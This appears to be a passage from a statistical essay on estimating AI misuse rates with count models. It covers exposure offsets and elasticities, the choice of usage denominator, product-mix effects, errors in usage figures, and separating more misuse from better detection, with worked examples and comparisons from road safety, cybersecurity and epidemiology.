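The Randomised Badger Culling Trial shows how much these choices can affect a result. It tested whether killing badgers reduces tuberculosis in English cattle by comparing ten culled areas with ten others. The original Poisson model estimated an 18.7% reduction in infected herds, with an interval from 6.2% to 29.4%. A model with the number of herds as an offset and a quasi-Poisson variance estimates a 13.6% reduction, with an interval from a 31.3% reduction to an 8.6% increase. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses*, defend the original result and object that a single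 area has too much influence on the quasi-Poisson fit. But they also report a model with an offset and a different variance formula, in which the reduction is 13.7% and only just significant. So the offset seems to account for most of the change in the estimate, while the treatment of overdispersion determines whether the reduction is statistically significant.

### When events do not rise in proportion to usage

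An offset assumes that twice as many conversations bring twice as many misuse events, other things being equal. That may be wrong. If a fixed number of fraudsters use a chatbot and all its new customers are students doing homework, usage can double without any increase in fraud. To allow for this, one can estimate the coefficient on log E(t) instead of setting it to 1:

log λ(t) = ε log E(t) + β₀ + s(t) + β₁x₁(t) + …

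The coefficient ε is the exposure elasticity, the percentage change in expected events for a 1% change in usage. In the invented service, usage tripled and flags grew 2.25-fold. With an elasticity of log 2.25 / log 3, or about 0.74, growth in usage accounts for the whole increase, and the model needs no change over time. Other elasticities leave something for time to explain:

| Elasticity | Increase in flags from tripled usage | Remaining change over time |
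|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.73-fold | × 1.30 |
| 0.74 | 2.25-fold | none |
| 1.00 | 3.00-fold | × 0.75 |
| 1.20 | 3.74-fold | × 0.60 |

Every row fits the two counts perfectly, and the 25% drop in flags per conversation is the same in all of them. But the rows imply different flag counts if usage had not grown, and they give different forecasts. If usage fell back to 100 million conversations and nothing else changed, a model with an elasticity of 1 would predict 150 flags, and one with an elasticity of 0.74 would predict 200.

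A convenient way to test whether events are proportional to usage is to include log E(t) twice, as an offset and as an ordinary covariate. The covariate's coefficient is then ε − 1, which is zero if they are proportional. *Complementary Goodness of Fit Procedure for Crash Frequency Models* (2022) does this for vehicles that leave the road, because drivers are expected to pay more attention in heavier traffic.

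### Crashes and traffic

In *Traffic volume and crashes*, Høye and Hesjevoll (2020) collected 521 crash models from 118 road safety studies that estimated this elasticity. The pooled elasticity for all crashes was 0.875, with an interval from 0.826 to 0.923, so a road with twice the traffic has about 83% more crashes. The elasticity was 0.552 for single-vehicle crashes and 1.210 for multi-vehicle crashes, because a collision between vehicles needs a second vehicle, and the opportunities for one grow faster than traffic does. The pooled figure therefore depends on the mix of crashes, and an elasticity for all AI misuse would presumably depend on the mix of misuse.

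*Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) tests the offset on 2.9 million crashes on Ohio roads between 2013 and 2025. The first version of the model used one traffic elasticity for all roads and the length of each road segment as an offset. It overpredicted crashes by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 on the busiest roads and the longest segments. A second version, which estimated the length elasticity and let the traffic elasticity differ between types of road, predicted much better. The traffic elasticities were between 0.49 and 0.70, and the length elasticity was 0.69. All are below the 1 that an offset assumes, even the one for length, where proportionality seems almost a matter of geometry.

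These are mostly comparisons between roads, so they are a doubtful guide to what happens when traffic on one road grows. Busy roads tend to be wider and better built. Elvik, who reviewed the evidence for "safety in numbers" with Bjørnskau, concluded that no study had controlled adequately for such differences, so one can't read the elasticities as causal effects. *Relationship Between Traffic Volume and Accident Frequency at Intersections* (2020) used hourly data from 120 intersections in Adelaide and found a roughly proportional relationship at lower traffic volumes. Applying 0.875, or any other figure from roads, to chatbots would be a mistake. But proportionality is an empirical claim for chatbots too, and it often fails in road safety, the field where people have checked it most.

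Poor usage data can also make the estimated elasticity lower than the true one. Random errors add variation to measured usage that is unrelated to the number of events, which flattens the estimated slope. The Ohio study, where only 31% of road segments had traffic counts, includes a simulation with a true elasticity of 0.70 and 70% of the traffic figures missing. Filling the gaps from road characteristics first and then fitting the crash model gave 0.389, with a narrow interval that excluded the true value. Estimating traffic and crashes together gave 0.701. Guessing a chatbot's usage from app downloads or web visits should flatten the slope in the same way. An estimate of 0.74 could come from a true elasticity of 1 if the errors in the usage figures have about a third of the variance of real usage.

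### Usage that only grows

More data ought to separate the elasticity from a change over time, but a longer record of steady growth adds almost nothing. If usage grows at a constant rate g, then log E(t) = a + gt, which is a straight line in time. Add a time trend γt to the model and the two terms combine:

ε log E(t) + γt = εa + (εg + γ)t

The data determine only the sum εg + γ, because log usage and time are collinear. An elasticity of 1 with a falling rate and an elasticity of 0.74 with a constant rate predict the same counts, however long the series runs.

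Real usage is never perfectly smooth, so its collinearity with time is not quite complete. Suppose a hypothetical service gets about 30 flags a week for two years, and its usage triples every year and typically strays 5% from that path in a given week. The Poisson margin of error for the elasticity is about ±0.06 if the model has no time trend and about ±0.70 if it has a straight-line trend. The first margin is so small only because the model without a trend attributes all the growth in flags to usage by assumption.

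The badger trial has a version of this problem. Its designers had grouped neighbouring areas, and the original model gave each group its own term. With those terms included, the estimated elasticity of infected herds with respect to the number of herds was 0.05, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.53. In *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) call this estimate biologically implausible because it means that areas with more herds have hardly any more infected ones. A model without the group terms or a culling effect, which used herds multiplied by years of observation, gave 0.51 (0.32 to 0.70). The researchers suspect that the group terms were collinear with herd numbers. A separate term for every month could likewise be collinear with a chatbot's usage.

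The remedy is variation in usage that is unrelated to time. An outage is probably the cleanest source. If a fault removes half the conversations for a day and flags fall by half, the elasticity is close to 1. But one day yields few flags, and scammers interrupted by the outage may do twice as much the next day.

Weekends provide far more data. If the imaginary service has half as many conversations on Saturdays and Sundays, daily counts would narrow the margin to about ±0.14, even with a time trend. This assumes that weekend users are as likely to misuse the service as weekday users, but office workers who don't use it on Saturdays may well be less likely to misuse it. Launches cause large jumps in usage but also change the product, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the extra users from that of the new model's abilities.

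Regional data can help distinguish a falling rate from an elasticity below 1, because usage grows faster in some countries than in others. The road economist Fridstrom (2011) used monthly data from all the provinces of Norway in this way, and found that the elasticity varied with how full the roads were. For the chatbot, suppose that two regions each began with 50 million conversations and 100 flags. One grew to 200 million conversations and the other to 100 million, and together they then had 450 flags. If the elasticity is 1 and the rate fell equally in both, we should expect 300 flags in the first region and 150 in the second. If the rate did not change and the elasticity is about 0.75, we should expect 282 and 168. In a single pair of quarters, the difference between these predictions is only about one standard error, so a company would need many regions or many quarters to choose between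 the two explanations.

These sources may not measure the same elasticity. During an outage, existing users do less, whereas growth brings in new users. If new users are less inclined to misuse the service, the elasticity could be 1 for outages and 0.74 for growth, and both estimates would be correct. Next year's flags depend on the growth elasticity, which is harder to estimate.

Collinearity shows up as wide intervals. Leaving out the time trend narrows them but can produce a spurious regression, in which two series appear related because both are rising. Suppose the chatbot company's workforce grew 1.5-fold while flags grew 2.25-fold. A regression of flags on staff would give an elasticity of 2, and with two years of smooth weekly figures the interval around it would be very narrow. Other growing series, such as the number of electric cars or podcasts, would fit nearly as well, so a good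 fit to the totals is not evidence that usage is driving them. Analysts can guard against spurious regression by relating weekly changes in flags to weekly changes in usage, or by checking whether the model's errors stay positive or negative for months at a time.

### What calendar terms remove

Calendar terms adjust for variation that repeats. A quarter with more public holidays should not look safer just because people were away, and a Saturday should not set off an alarm just because it differs from a Friday. If the offset uses daily conversations, it already accounts for lower weekend usage, so the Saturday term measures the difference in flags per conversation. For example, if conversations halve on Saturdays but flags fall by only 30%, the rate ratio for Saturday is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. If the company knows only its quarterly usage, the Saturday term combines the drop in usage with the rise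 in the rate.

Health researchers usually add a flexible trend as well. *Potential for early warning of viral influenza activity in the community* models daily influenza diagnoses in hospital emergency departments using terms for weekdays, public holidays and school holidays, plus a spline (a smooth curve made of joined polynomials). Subtracting the curve removes slow changes that can obscure the start of an epidemic, leaving only short-term variation.

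Slow change may be what a study of misuse needs to measure. If the misuse rate doubles gradually over a year, a flexible curve will follow it closely, and an analyst who then subtracts the curve, or looks only at the other coefficients, will miss the increase. The curve will probably also absorb the effect of a safeguard that the company introduces over six months. If a safeguard works overnight, its coefficient may still show the effect, because a smooth curve can't follow a sudden change.

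The more flexible the curve, the more it absorbs. *Short-Term Effects of Climate Variability on Childhood Diarrhoea in Bangladesh* explains that too little flexibility misses the long-term pattern and too much overfits the data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alternative adjustment for seasonality and long-term time-trend in time-series analysis*, point out that the standard adjustment suits causes that vary from day to day but has problems with those that change over months or years. Usage and the misuse rate both change on this slower timescale.

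It is often better to keep the curve and report it because, with usage as an offset, it estimates how the observed rate has changed, on a log scale. This assumes an elasticity of 1, so the analyst should redo the calculation with other values, such as 0.75 and 1.25, and show how much the curve changes.

### Following accounts instead of totals

A company with records of individual accounts has another option. Andersen and Gill extended the proportional hazards model to events that can happen to the same individual more than once, such as hospital admissions. In the form in *On reporting results from randomized controlled trials with recurrent events*, which lets the covariates change over time, the intensity for account i would be

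λᵢ(t) = Yᵢ(t) λ₀(t) exp(β′Zᵢ(t))

Yᵢ(t) is 1 while account i is open and under observation, and 0 otherwise. The baseline λ₀(t) is common to all accounts, and Zᵢ(t) holds the account's covariates, such as its age, country or type of subscription. Exposure is the time each account spends at risk. Without covariates, summing the intensities over all accounts gives λ₀(t) times the number of open accounts, which is again the model with an offset.

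The model estimates the effects of covariates, such as account age, by comparing each flagged account with all the others that were open at the moment of the flag. Suppose a million accounts are open, 100,000 of them less than a week old, and new accounts have five times the risk of old ones. The chance that a given flag belongs to a new account is then 500,000 / (500,000 + 900,000), or about 36%. In practice the ratio of five is unknown and is estimated from the observed share of flags that belong to new accounts. The baseline cancels out of the comparison, as it does in the proportional hazards model, and so does any growth or seasonal pattern that affects all accounts equally.

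This can explain an elasticity below 1. Suppose the original users of the invented service still have 100 million conversations and 200 flags, while newcomers have 200 million conversations and 250 flags. The total is 450 flags, as before. The original users' rate is still 2.0 per million and the newcomers' is 1.25, so the overall rate fell by 25% without any user behaving differently. Analysts can see this in account records but not in quarterly totals.

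The simplest version of the model assumes that an account's risk does not depend on its earlier events, as *Simulating recurrent event data with hazard functions* notes. But a scammer who has just got away with one fraud is surely more likely than average to try another. One solution, from a study of psychiatric admissions, *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions*, is to add a covariate such as the number of previous events. Another study of readmissions, *The Revolving Door Phenomenon Revisited*, covers 37,697 hospital stays by 17,415 patients and uses standard errors that allow for the correlation between stays by the same patient. Both corrections work only within an account, so they do not link accounts that belong to the same gang.

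Time at risk is also a crude measure of use. An account that someone opened and forgot counts as much as one that runs all day, so the company would want to include each account's conversation count, either as an offset or with an estimated elasticity. Bans also lower the baseline, even if none of the remaining users has changed, because they set Yᵢ(t) to zero for the accounts most likely to offend and leave a safer group behind. If a banned scammer comes back under a new name, the model treats the new account as a different user with no history of misuse.

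## Which measure of usage should misuse be divided by?

The invented chatbot service measures its usage in conversations. It could just as well use people, accounts, messages, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or the hours that AI agents spend working on tasks. The choice can decide whether misuse appears to rise or fall. Suppose the service kept all six records for the two quarters in which it flagged 200 and 450 misuse events:

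| Unit | Usage, first quarter | Usage, a year later | Flags per unit, first quarter | Flags per unit, a year later | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million | 20 per million | 22.5 per million | +13% |
| Accounts | 12 million | 27 million | 16.7 per million | 16.7 per million | none |
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million | 2.0 per million | 1.5 per million | −25% |
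| Messages | 500 million | 1,800 million | 0.40 per million | 0.25 per million | −38% |
| Tokens | 0.2 trillion | 2 trillion | 1,000 per trillion | 225 per trillion | −78% |
| Agent hours | 1 million | 12 million | 200 per million | 37.5 per million | −81% |

The flags are the same in every row. Over the year, users had more conversations each, conversations grew longer, and the newer model produced far more tokens per message. Misuse rose by 13% per user but fell by 78% per token, so a critic could truthfully report an increase and the company a decrease.

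A misuse rate is easier to interpret when the unit of usage matches the event. If an event is a flagged conversation, dividing by conversations gives the share of conversations that the service flagged. If an event is a banned account, the natural denominator is the number of open accounts, since bans per trillion tokens mean very little.

Even a matched unit can become more or less common while the amount of misuse stays the same. If a redesign keeps people in one long thread, the number of conversations falls and the rate per conversation rises. Scammers who open new accounts after a ban add to the number of accounts. A faster agent does the same work in fewer hours. Tokens are probably the least stable unit, because reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more of them for marginal gains in performance, as Trout and colleagues point out.

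### Opportunity and background volume

Lin and colleagues write that "the denominator defines the question". In their account, an event happens when a system's behaviour meets an opportunity for that event, so the denominator should count opportunities. For example, each mile an automated car drives is an opportunity for a crash. Miles still differ, and Lin and colleagues note that companies test on different routes and in different vehicles.

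A conversation is an opportunity for deliberate misuse only if the user might want to do harm, and usage figures do not identify those users. A student's homework conversation, for example, adds to total usage but is not an opportunity for fraud.

Some harms from AI resemble car crashes, in that more usage creates more opportunities for them. A chatbot can give bad medical advice in any conversation about symptoms. An agent that browses the web can encounter instructions that an attacker has hidden on a page, so hours of browsing are a reasonable measure of opportunity for that attack. For fake kidnapping calls, the opportunities are closer to the number of people a scammer can phone, which no AI company's usage figures measure.

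Dividing by background volume produces dilution. Suppose a fixed group of attackers causes 2,000 misuse events a quarter on the invented service, which catches one in ten. Ordinary use then triples, while the attackers carry on exactly as before:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million |
| Actual misuse events | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flags | 200 | 200 |
| Misuse events per million conversations | 20 | 6.7 |

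The misuse rate has fallen by two thirds, although the attackers haven't changed and there are as many victims as before. If the company had introduced a safeguard between the two quarters, anyone fitting a model with conversations as an offset would estimate that the safeguard cut the misuse rate by 67%. The offset assumes an exposure elasticity of one, but here it is zero. A company could get the same result by launching a free version or by adding its model to a popular product. Google, for instance, runs AI on every search query, which Trout and colleagues say inflates its token figures.

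A company can limit dilution by narrowing the denominator. For phishing, it could count only conversations where someone drafts an email or builds a web page, much as Mengesha and colleagues used only the relevant conversations for self-harm. It would then have to classify all its traffic, and any change in the classifier would change the rate. Reporting the number of events next to the rate takes less work, and would have shown at once that the attackers were as active as ever.

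### Cybercrime and the size of the internet

In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, the political scientist Eric Jardine (2015) argued that cybersecurity problems should be measured relative to the size of the internet. He objected that security firms reported attacks as raw totals or yearly increases while the internet itself was growing fast. He took figures for 2008 to 2014 on software vulnerabilities, malicious websites, web-based attacks and the cost of data breaches, and divided them by various measures of the internet's size, including users, email users, smartphones sold, domains, websites, data traffic and Google searches.

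In more than 30 comparisons, the normalised figures always looked better than the raw ones. The number of newly discovered vulnerabilities and the cost of responding to a breach both rose, but fell relative to the size of the internet. Botnets and malicious domains declined on both measures, but faster after normalisation. Across the full sample, the cost of detecting and escalating breaches rose on both measures, but more slowly after normalisation. Jardine concluded that cyberspace was "actually far safer than commonly thought".

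The agreement between the comparisons is limited evidence that security improved. Dividing any series by a growing one lowers its growth, so the normalised figures would have looked better whatever had happened to security. The cases in which the trend reversed are more informative, but some of them seem to reflect only growth in the number of users. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and a billion new internet users do not by themselves create more flaws, although they give each flaw more potential victims. Vulnerabilities per user can therefore fall while each user faces more of them. Users are a better denominator for web-based attacks, because each user is a possible target.

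The security researcher Dan Geer (2015) agreed with Jardine that raw counts mislead, but doubted that a new divisor was enough. He argued that the right denominator is the number of things that could have gone wrong, which nobody can count in a system as complex as the internet. Dividing by an estimate of it would be "correct in spirit" but irrelevant if the estimate were wrong. He also objected that if losses follow a power law, a few enormous events can dominate the total, so a falling frequency of ordinary attacks is poor evidence of safety. This second objection applies to AI misuse too, because incidents differ so much in severity.

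The Register's *Cyber-security's dirty little secret* (2015) was more dismissive, putting "research" in quotation marks and pointing to "relatively poor data". Jardine had himself warned that his data gave at best a partial view. His *Mind the denominator* (2018) still argued for normalising but conceded that doing so "cannot make bad measures good". The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) found that policymakers still cannot describe empirically how secure the digital world is.

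### When the mix of use changes

A shift between products can move the overall rate, just as the arrival of less risky newcomers did in the account records. Suppose another invented company offers a chat website and an API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to its model. For simplicity, each session on the API counts as a conversation. The API has four times the rate of flags, and its share of use grows from 10% to 50%:

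| | Conversations, first year | Flags | Rate per million | Conversations, second year | Flags | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90 million | 90 | 1.0 | 150 million | 150 | 1.0 |
| API | 10 million | 40 | 4.0 | 150 million | 600 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100 million | 130 | 1.3 | 300 million | 750 | 2.5 |

The overall rate nearly doubles, although neither product's rate has changed. To remove the effect, we can standardise the rate, as demographers do when they compare deaths in countries with young and old populations. We choose a fixed mix, such as the first year's, and apply it to both years:

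standardised rate = 0.9 × chat rate + 0.1 × API rate

This gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.3 in both years. The unadjusted figure of 2.5 still correctly describes the second year.

The overall rate can rise even when the rate for every product falls. If both rates had fallen by a fifth, to 0.8 and 3.2, the overall rate would still have risen from 1.3 to 2.0, while the standardised rate would have fallen to 1.04. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Jardine (2017) argued in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong* that many apparently worsening trends in cybersecurity may conceal improvements in this way.

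Standardising works best when the products' rates move together. Suppose instead that the chat rate falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the API rate rises from 4.0 to 5.0. With the first year's mix, the standardised rate falls from 1.3 to 0.95. With the second year's mix, it rises from 2.5 to 2.75. Neither mix is more correct, so the company should publish the two rates separately. The first year's mix also gives no weight to a product launched after the first year, however much misuse it attracts.

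Besides products, the groups could be countries, free and paying users, or new and old accounts. For AI in hospitals, Santoro wants denominators split by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because a single rate can hide unequal treatment. For misuse, the best groups are probably those whose misuse rates differ widely and whose shares of usage are changing fast.

### Which usage figures exist

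A company can choose among all these units, but outsiders have to use what it publishes. For ChatGPT, this is mostly the number of users, which OpenAI tends to announce irregularly, at events and press briefings. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites over 750 million weekly users by September 2025, from a study done with OpenAI, and 800 million in early October, from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

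OpenAI announced more than 900 million users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At the end of July it reported more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November, 200 million more than two months earlier. At the start of December OpenAI again put the number above 1.2 billion and said more than 100 million of them were paying.

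These user counts are round numbers published at irregular dates, and "active" may mean active in a week or in a month. DataReportal cites an analysis that puts ChatGPT's monthly users at about 1.3 times its weekly users, and notes that OpenAI's own figures are well above outside estimates. User counts do not measure how much each person uses the service, and they leave out nearly all business use through the API.

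Figures for messages seem to appear less often. Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT now answers 2.5 billion queries a day*, reports the total that OpenAI disclosed in July 2025, including 330 million messages a day from the United States. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* compares this total with about one billion a day in December 2024, which implies 2.5-fold growth in roughly eight months. Trout and colleagues, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put message growth from 2024 to 2025 at 5.8-fold. These growth figures may differ only because of the dates chosen to represent each year, but an analyst would get a very different misuse rate depending on which one they used.

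Token totals cover use by software as well as by people, but companies count tokens differently, and a total that includes every web search is mostly background volume. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes token counts for each model. Those counts cover only its own traffic, and its customers may not be typical.

Because no single series is adequate, Trout and colleagues averaged several. Their index combines ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens and business spending on APIs, with the spending counted twice. The index grew about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025. Without Gemini's users it would have grown 15-fold, and without ChatGPT's users 34-fold. A similar index of incidents grew less than fourfold, so incidents relative to usage fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell clearly in 44 of the 45 versions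 that left out one or two series.

These tests show that the fall does not depend on one bad series. They cannot detect a fault that all the series share, and every series measures volume rather than opportunities for harm. The index averages growth in people, messages, tokens and dollars, so it has no unit and nobody can convert the result into incidents per conversation. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional and not definitive. The result is reasonable evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence that any given use became safer.

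### Open-weight models and downloads

None of the companies' figures cover open-weight models run privately. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer without reporting the use to anybody. The usual substitute is the number of downloads from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains why this number can understate or overstate usage. A company may download a model once and serve it to many customers, while bots and automated tests may download a small model repeatedly without anyone using it. Some downloads also go through other sites, such as ModelScope. The report nevertheless finds a strong correlation between downloads and the available data on usage. This supports using downloads to compare the popularity of models, but it isn't enough to work out how many conversations each download represents.

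Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, built a denominator largely from downloads. They wanted to compare attacks, such as poisoning training data or copying a model through an API, across families of models without penalising popular models for attracting more reports. These are attacks on AI systems rather than misuse of them, but the problem with the denominator is the same.

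They combined four measures for each family: installations of its software package, downloads of the model, downloads of ready-made software containers, and citations of the original research paper. They put the four on a common scale, averaged them to get a score z, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1:

w = (z − lowest z) / (highest z − lowest z + 0.0001)

The adjusted number of attacks is the raw number divided by w + 0.0001, where w is the weight. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together had 218 attacks and a weight of 0.92, which gives 237. Small adapted versions of BERT, an older language model, had 37 attacks, but their weight of 0.19 raises this to 195 and moves them from fifth place to second.

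The weight is an index of popularity, so doubling a model's use does not double its weight. If the weights measured exposure, people would have used the two GPT models only about five times as much as the BERT variants, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. Downloads miss people who use ChatGPT on a website, and citations measure academic interest rather than use. The least popular family has a weight of zero, so a single attack on it would become 10,000 after adjustment.

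Foundjem and colleagues also left out each of the four measures in turn, and the top five models moved by at most one place. But some of the top models in that test, such as GPT-J and PaLM-2, do not appear in the table of adjusted counts, so it is hard to tell how far the test supports the table. Even a stable ranking would not show that the index measures exposure.

### What an error in usage does to the rate

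If measured usage is k times true usage, the estimated misuse rate is the correct rate divided by k. A constant k, like a constant detection probability, cancels when we take the ratio of the rates in two periods. For example, a company that always counts 80% of its conversations overstates its rate by 25% every year, so the percentage change from year to year is still correct.

Comparisons are misleading when k changes. Given DataReportal's factor of 1.3, an analyst who divides by weekly users one year and monthly users the next would see the rate fall by 23% even if nothing else changed. Coverage can change too. Suppose a public database records misuse of all models, but the usage figures cover only large companies' services. If private use of open-weight models grows and the figures' coverage falls from 90% to 70% of all use, the estimated rate rises by 29% even if the true rate is constant.

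When usage is growing fast, the misuse rate depends on the date of the usage figure. ChatGPT went from about 1.0 to 1.2 billion weekly users in the two months before November 2026. If growth was steady, the average was about 1.1 billion, so dividing two months of events by the final figure would make the rate 8% too low.

Random errors widen the uncertainty, and standard software does not show this, because it treats the offset as exactly known. For the invented service's original two quarters, the estimated rate ratio was 0.75, with a Poisson interval from 0.63 to 0.89. If each quarter's number of conversations has an independent error of about 10%, the standard error of the log ratio becomes

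√(1/200 + 1/450 + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.165

The interval now runs from 0.54 to 1.04, so the data no longer establish that the rate fell. Collecting more flags would shrink only the first two terms, so the standard error could not go below 0.14 even with unlimited flags.

When the size of the error is unknown, one can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the result. The service's flags grew 2.25-fold while its measured conversations tripled, so its observed rate fell. If conversations had really grown only 2.25-fold, the rate would not have fallen.

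## Can the model tell more misuse from better detection?

Even with a perfect record of usage, the counts depend only on the product of the misuse rate and the detection probability. Suppose misuse events follow a Poisson process and the service catches each one with probability p, independently of the others. The events it catches then form a Poisson process too, with intensity

λ(t) = E(t) × r(t) × p(t)

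The rate of detected misuse is λ = E·r·p, where E is exposure, r is the misuse rate per unit of exposure, and p is the probability that misuse is detected. The log-likelihood depends on r and p only through λ, so doubling r and halving p leaves it unchanged.

The invented chatbot service flagged 2.0 events per million conversations in the first quarter and 1.5 a year later. This time, suppose it caught 40% of misuse in the first quarter, so that the true rate was 5.0 per million:

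| Detection probability a year later | True rate, first quarter | True rate a year later | Change in misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −50% |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 3.75 | −25% |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | +50% |

All four rows predict the recorded counts exactly, 200 flags and then 450. A regression with usage as an offset gives the 25% fall, because leaving detection out of the model means assuming it was constant. The interval for the rate ratio, 0.63 to 0.89, reflects chance variation but not the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

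The variance of the counts doesn't help distinguish more misuse from better detection either. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) note in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* that if the true counts follow a negative binomial distribution, the recorded counts do too, with the same dispersion parameter and a mean multiplied by the detection probability p. Detection therefore affects the variance only through the mean.

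### A separate equation for detection

Statisticians have tried to separate the true rate from the probability of detection by giving each its own covariates. In the Pogit model (short for Poisson-logit), the logarithm of the true rate depends on one set of variables, and the log-odds of detection, log(p/(1 − p)), depend on another. For the chatbot, the equation for the rate might include the release of a new model, and the equation for detection might include the number of investigators.

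If the same variables may appear in both the misuse and detection equations, every solution with misuse rate r and detection probability p has a mirror image that fits equally well, with misuse rate r × p/(1 − p) and detection probability 1 − p. This is true even though the equations have different shapes, since a probability cannot exceed one. For example, if misuse halved from 5.0 to 2.5 per million while detection rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the mirror image would show misuse rising from 3.33 to 3.75 while detection fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, describe two ways to rule out the mirror image. The analyst can know in advance which way some variable moves detection, for instance that extra investigators raise it, or can find a variable that affects detection but not the true rate.

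The estimates may still be very imprecise. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations with one covariate for the true rate and an unrelated one for detection. The 95% interval for the second covariate's effect included zero no matter how strongly it affected detection, so the estimates could not show whether it raised or lowered detection. The simulated observations averaged fewer than two true events each, so a service with 30 flags a week would get more precise estimates, unless its team of investigators had grown in step with its usage.

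Putting a variable in the wrong equation can be worse than leaving it out. When Stoner and colleagues swapped the two covariates in a simulation, their estimates of the true counts were less accurate than those from a model with no covariates. They suggest omitting a variable if there is substantial doubt about which equation it belongs in. Misuse data often raise this doubt, because a new model may make fraud easier and launch on the same day as a new classifier.

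Stoner and colleagues applied their model to tuberculosis in Brazil, using World Health Organization estimates that the country detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Starting from these figures, the model could estimate which regions missed more cases than others. Cases were about two thirds as likely to be reported in regions where few patients started treatment within a day as in regions where nearly all did. In simulations, starting from a wrong detection rate with too little uncertainty gave wrong corrected counts with misleadingly narrow intervals. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI misuse in general, so a company that wants to use such a model has to measure detection itself.

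### What changes detection on the observer's side

A better classifier raises p. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a conversation, for example from 0.9 to 0.8, also raises p, but it flags more innocent conversations too. Because misuse is rare, false alarms can outnumber real events. A classifier that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 100,000 adds 10 false alarms per million conversations, compared with 5 real events. Unless people check the flags, a new threshold may change the count mainly by changing the number of false alarms.

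Hiring investigators raises the count if there was a backlog of unread flags. Changing a policy's definitions changes what counts as an event. If a company bans scripts for romance scams that it used to tolerate, its count rises immediately, and the analyst should either start a new series or apply one definition to both periods.

Events have to pass through more stages to reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. The probabilities multiply, so if 80% of events get through each stage, 26% reach the database, and raising any one stage to 90% increases the count by an eighth. An event can also enter twice. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an incident may appear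 as a new one.

When a new reporting duty takes effect, the regulator's count of incidents will jump even if nothing else changes. The EU's AI Act and a California law on frontier AI both require certain serious incidents to be reported, and a New York law follows in 2027. Public counts may not rise, because according to Mengesha and colleagues none of these laws requires the reports to be published. Rules can also change after reporting has begun. Lin and colleagues point out that California has expanded what companies testing self-driving cars must report, which makes earlier and later periods harder to compare.

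Attackers also lower p when they learn to evade detection, but they don't announce when this happens. A company can log the date of each change it makes to detection and add an indicator for that change to the model. The indicator's coefficient then estimates the change's effect on detection, provided that misuse did not change on the same day.

### Reporting delay and media attention

Reporting delay makes the most recent months look safer than they were, because some of their events have not reached the database yet. If F(d) is the share of eventually recorded events that enter the database within d months of occurring, then dividing a month's count so far by F(d) estimates its final count. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. For example, if 12 events from the past month are on record and 20% usually arrive that quickly, the estimate is 12/0.2 = 60. Its standard error is about 17, because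 it is based on only 12 events.

Abraham and colleagues applied nowcasting to deepfake incidents. After 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of the recorded incidents arrived within four months. They corrected the counts for the latest four months and capped the correction at five times the recorded count. For self-driving cars, the mean delay was 170 days, so recent counts need correcting over a longer period.

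The method assumes that delays stay the same. If editors work faster and 40% of events now arrive in the first month, the 12 events on record imply a final count of 30, but the old correction gives 60. Nowcasting also cannot recover events that nobody ever reports, because it corrects only the part of p that depends on time since the event.

To adjust for media attention, Abraham and colleagues added the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" to their model as a covariate. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). They then treated the difference between recorded and predicted incidents as the signal of real risk.

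Adjusting for search volume works if attention affects only reporting, but people also search for deepfakes because there are more of them. Suppose a wave of fraud doubles the number of deepfake incidents, and news of it raises searches by one standard deviation. The model predicts 1.88 times as many incidents from the searches alone, so after the adjustment the real doubling appears as an increase of only about 6% (2/1.88 ≈ 1.06).

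Leaving attention out of the model is risky too. Cruise, which operated driverless taxis in California, suspended its service in October 2023. The collisions it had to report to the state fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but self-driving incidents in the media-based database rose slightly over the following six months, though not by a statistically significant amount. An analyst could fit the model with and without the attention covariate and treat the difference between the results as uncertainty about detection.

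### Earthquake catalogues and epidemic tests

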